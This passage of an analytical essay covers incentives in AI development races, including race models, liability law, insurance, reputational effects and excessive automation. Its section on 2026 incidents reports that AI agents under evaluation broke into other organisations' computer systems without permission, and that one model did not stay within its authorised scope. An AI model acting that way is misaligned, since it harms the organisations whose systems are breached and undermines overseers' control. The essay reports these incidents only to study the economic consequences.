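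Suppose two teams, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, start at a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts safety by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, and loses 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, so both teams cut. They keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The risk of disaster is then 50%, and neither team has improved its even chance of winning.

Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 1.

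| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make these races more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also rises when teams know more about how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop its precautions.

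The model includes no customers, courts or regulators, and the teams choose their precautions only once. It also has a single winner, so it fits a race to build one world-changing system much better than it fits the driverless taxi market, where Waymo's lead hasn't stopped Tesla from entering.

### Can rivals hold each other back?

In newer models, companies respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady but slower rate. Once the leading AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study is for both firms to race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what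 each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose, for illustration, that both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced and by 10% if they slowed down to match safety research. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, slowing down earns the firms more in total only when that risk is above 10% a year. Most people would find a risk of 5% a year appalling, but it wouldn't be enough to make slowing down more profitable, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Even above 10%, each firm might still gain by racing while the other slows down.

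Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, which seems to contradict Armstrong's result about information. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react to each other. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and expecting this response helps to restrain both.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) distinguishes two reasons for racing. Each lab bears only part of the risk its speed creates, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win the commercial prize. In his example, three labs race from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human experts in every field.

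| Case | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the risk it adds | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for every lab | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from putting the research share for that case into Gan's formula.) The second row shows roughly what liability could achieve if a court could charge each lab for the whole risk to the industry. That would more than halve the risk, but much would remain because the prize would still reward speed. If just one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the risk would fall less, to 57%.

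These figures describe a scenario and don't estimate the real danger. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that real labs behave this way. When he started from 25%, the common rule reduced the risk to about 4%.

One experiment gives reason to doubt that penalties alone would be enough. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 people, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found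 no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The participants were volunteers playing for small sums, so companies with legal departments may behave differently. But if managers respond similarly, the same fine will deter a company less when it is losing.

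### What does the law make companies pay for?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive should raise the share of the loss that some AI companies bear. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, including software, even if customers use it over the internet. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

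Proving a defect in a neural network could still be very hard, so courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence. If it doesn't, they can presume that the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. A manufacturer can also be liable for a fault that arises after the sale if it comes from an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. This matters for robots and cars, whose behaviour can change suddenly when the maker updates their software.

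Only individuals can claim under the directive. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg, the pedestrian can sue its manufacturer, but a company whose accounts are deleted by an AI agent has to rely on its contract or on other law. The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those caused by an AI that gives slightly biased financial advice to a million people. Physical harm is therefore better covered than financial harm.

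EU member states have been slow to put the directive into national law. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported that only Hungary had adopted its legislation by June, and according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. A separate directive on AI liability would have filled some of the gaps, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). In October 2026, Britain's Law Commission proposed bringing software and AI under strict liability, but it doesn't expect to make final recommendations until late 2027.

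Other laws require precautions before anyone gets hurt. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions depend on self-evolving machine learning. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines will also need a way for a supervisor to stop them remotely. Remote stopping is much weaker than having a human in the loop, because the machine can still act without approval, but it fits the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The requirement applies to careful and careless manufacturers alike, so the careful ones don't lose sales by complying.

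Illinois has chosen audits of AI developers. An audit can give customers and regulators some of the information that Askell and colleagues said those groups lacked, but it doesn't change who pays for an accident.

### Could insurers reward caution?

Insurance can make firms more careful or less, depending on whether the insurer can tell how careful each client is. The insurer has a reason to find out, because it has to pay for its clients' accidents. In the example at the start, errors cost an average of $200 a job without a reviewer and $100 with one, and the reviewer costs $20. If the firm has to pay for all its errors and the insurer charges for each risk accurately, keeping the reviewer saves $100 a job in premiums. But if the insurer can't tell which clients use reviewers, it has to charge them all the same. A client that dismisses its reviewer then saves $20 a job, and the insurer pays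 for the extra errors.

Insurers don't yet have many years of claims data on which to judge the risks of AI. They also worry about correlated losses, since one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Some have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced wording for 2026 that lets them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion. A firm without cover has to bear its own losses, which might make a large firm more careful, but a small one might take the risk and go bankrupt if things go badly.

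Other insurers see AI risk as a new market. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began selling cover for losses from faulty AI through underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Its scheme comes closest to charging careful firms less, but it is too new to show whether insured agents cause less harm.

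Insurance is least likely to help with the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The average harm is $10 million a year, but the company can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its own average loss is at most $100,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend $1 million a year on removing the risk, even though this would prevent harm worth ten times its cost. If the law required the company to carry $10 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be $1 million a year, and removing the risk would roughly pay for itself.

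But insurers may be unwilling to sell that much cover. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that developers police each other by forming a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Each member would have an interest in the others' safety because it would share the cost of their accidents.

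Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If such accidents were a hundred times as common as the $100 billion disaster, damages of $1 billion for each would cost the company an average of $10 million a year, equal to the disaster's full average annual harm. However, courts would have to judge how close an accident came to being a catastrophe and be willing to bankrupt a company over it. The proposal also does nothing about a disaster that isn't preceded by smaller accidents.

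### Did the incidents of 2026 cost the laboratories customers?

Reputation might make companies cautious even where courts and insurers don't. An unplanned test of this began in July 2026, when the public started to learn that some AI agents being evaluated by OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission.

OpenAI paused part of its training in August and more in September, after further incidents. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training and its outside cybersecurity evaluations. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

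On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model, even audits that made every lab raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power would cut the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would also race faster. The same safety effort under a common rule would cut it to 4%. The model can't show how good the audits would be.

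Customers do not seem to have fled.

| Company | Revenue, April to June 2026 | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion | +47% |
| OpenAI | About $6.7 billion | $10 billion | Nearly +50% |

Anthropic's figures come from its filing with the US financial regulator, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI's come from one unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Its figure for the earlier quarter is calculated from the growth rate. The companies have also counted revenue differently, so the table is better for comparing each with its own past than with the other.

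Reports about OpenAI since then have been inconsistent. Mills's *Scoop* (2026), an Axios report also citing unnamed sources, said annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion at the end of September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, with quarterly performance nearly 20% below the company's projections.

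The table doesn't show that buyers don't care about safety, because sales could have risen even if the incidents put many of them off. If Anthropic would otherwise have grown by 60%, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $18.5 billion, and the incidents would have cost it $1.5 billion without anyone noticing. Growth did slow from more than 140% in the previous quarter, although any company of that size would struggle to keep growing so fast. New models and lower prices were also attracting customers at the time.

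Buyers who did care had few alternatives, because both leading sellers had been involved and a company that had built its software around one model couldn't replace it in a week. The agents had also harmed outsiders rather than customers, so a bank could reasonably worry about a system that breaks into other people's computers and still believe its own accounts were safe. Some customers may have stayed because the companies disclosed the incidents and paused their work, in which case reputation was rewarding caution.

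OpenAI's business may have been flat in the autumn because customers were losing confidence, or because the company had shelved its next model and so had less to sell. If the delay was the cause, OpenAI's caution lost it business, as the race models predict. Price cuts and competition could also explain the lack of growth, and nobody outside the company has the figures to tell which mattered most.

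At least one large buyer has punished a seller for keeping restrictions on its AI. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a national security risk and barred it as a supplier after the company refused to lift limits on how the military could use its technology. Anthropic warned investors that its positions on safety could bring further political backlash. Yet in one year the number of organisations spending at least $100,000 annually with it rose from under 1,000 to nearly 12,000, so the restrictions evidently didn't deter most businesses.

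Investors' concerns were mainly financial. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in October after seeing its accounts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does, even though its chief executive called for slower development in September. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's position fits Gan's model quite well, because a lab that slowed alone would give up some of its chance at the prize and remove only part of the risk.

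### Do markets automate too much?

Some economists think competition would lead firms to replace too many workers even if AI never caused an accident. A firm can save money by automating a job even when society saves nothing. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019) that companies were putting too much effort into automating existing tasks and too little into creating new ones for people.

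Tax law can make it profitable to replace a worker with a machine that uses more resources. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at between 25.5% and 33.5%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Suppose a worker can do a job for $100 before tax, and a machine can do it for $110. With a 25% tax on labour and a 5% tax on machines, the worker costs the firm $125 and the machine $115.50. The firm saves $9.50 by buying the machine, although the machine uses $10 more in resources, and the government collects $19.50 less in tax.

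Wages can have the same effect. If a factory pays a worker $30 an hour and the worker's next best job would pay $20, the factory gains by installing a machine that does the work for $25 an hour. But society then spends $25 an hour on the machine to free labour worth $20 elsewhere, and the worker loses $10 an hour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines "so-so technologies" if they are just good enough to replace people but don't make anything much cheaper or better. Self-service checkouts are an example.

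P2 says that a system that acts delivers results better or more cheaply, but the lower cost can come entirely from the buyer paying less tax. P3 would still hold in that case, because markets spread whatever saves buyers money. Automation could then expand well beyond the point where it makes people richer.

Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that workers whose skills complement a machine become more valuable as it improves, so they can bargain for a share of the gains. Workers it can replace lose that bargaining power and perhaps their political influence too. They could then be unable to regain either, because the people who gained from automation would have little reason to share and the rest would have no way to make them. Brynjolfsson thinks engineers, executives and politicians all have excessive incentives to imitate human workers instead of extending what they can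 do. He also points out that automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of pottery and leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

The obvious remedy is to tax labour and capital more evenly. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that ideal tax rates would raise American employment by about 4%, and they also considered a modest tax on automation for cases where the government can't change the rates on labour and capital. Governments could also pay for research into tools that help nurses, teachers or electricians do more. However, a tax on automation is hard to design because the same product can help one person and replace another, as when software lets one accountant do the work of two.

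Some externalities can instead make automation too rare. If Waymo's figures are right and driverless taxis injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, pedestrians benefit without paying anyone, so a market could produce too few driverless taxis. The case for discouraging automation is therefore weakest where the machine does the job more safely than a worker, rather than just costing the firm less.

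### Can anyone steer the technology?

All these remedies assume that societies can influence which technologies they get. Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI intended to automate work, disputes this in *The future of AI is already written* (2025), arguing that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Inventors have repeatedly made the same discovery independently at about the same time, and civilisations that had no contact with each other developed farming, cities and writing. On this view, each technology becomes possible once earlier ones exist, and competition ensures that somebody adopts it. A country might try to allow only AI that assists workers, but Mechanize argues that full automation would be so much more productive that rivals would adopt it and the country would eventually have to follow.

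This is close to the argument from market selection, with countries in place of firms. It also suits a company that wants to sell automation, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The historical examples are better evidence that somebody will invent a technology than that everyone will use it equally. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Both countries knew the same physics and had similar engineers, but they made different choices that have lasted for years. Mechanize could reply that Germany had other ways to generate electricity, whereas nothing else could match a fully automated economy.

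The strength of that reply depends on what a country would lose by holding back. If Sytsma's median growth rates were right, then after twenty years a country that kept to tools would have a little over half the output of an otherwise identical country with agents, and the pressure to give in would be intense. But Acemoglu and Restrepo don't propose to ban agents. A tax system that treated the $100 worker and the $110 machine equally would stop the firm from buying that machine, leaving the country with more to spend. It would not stop the firm from buying a machine that could do the same job for $50.
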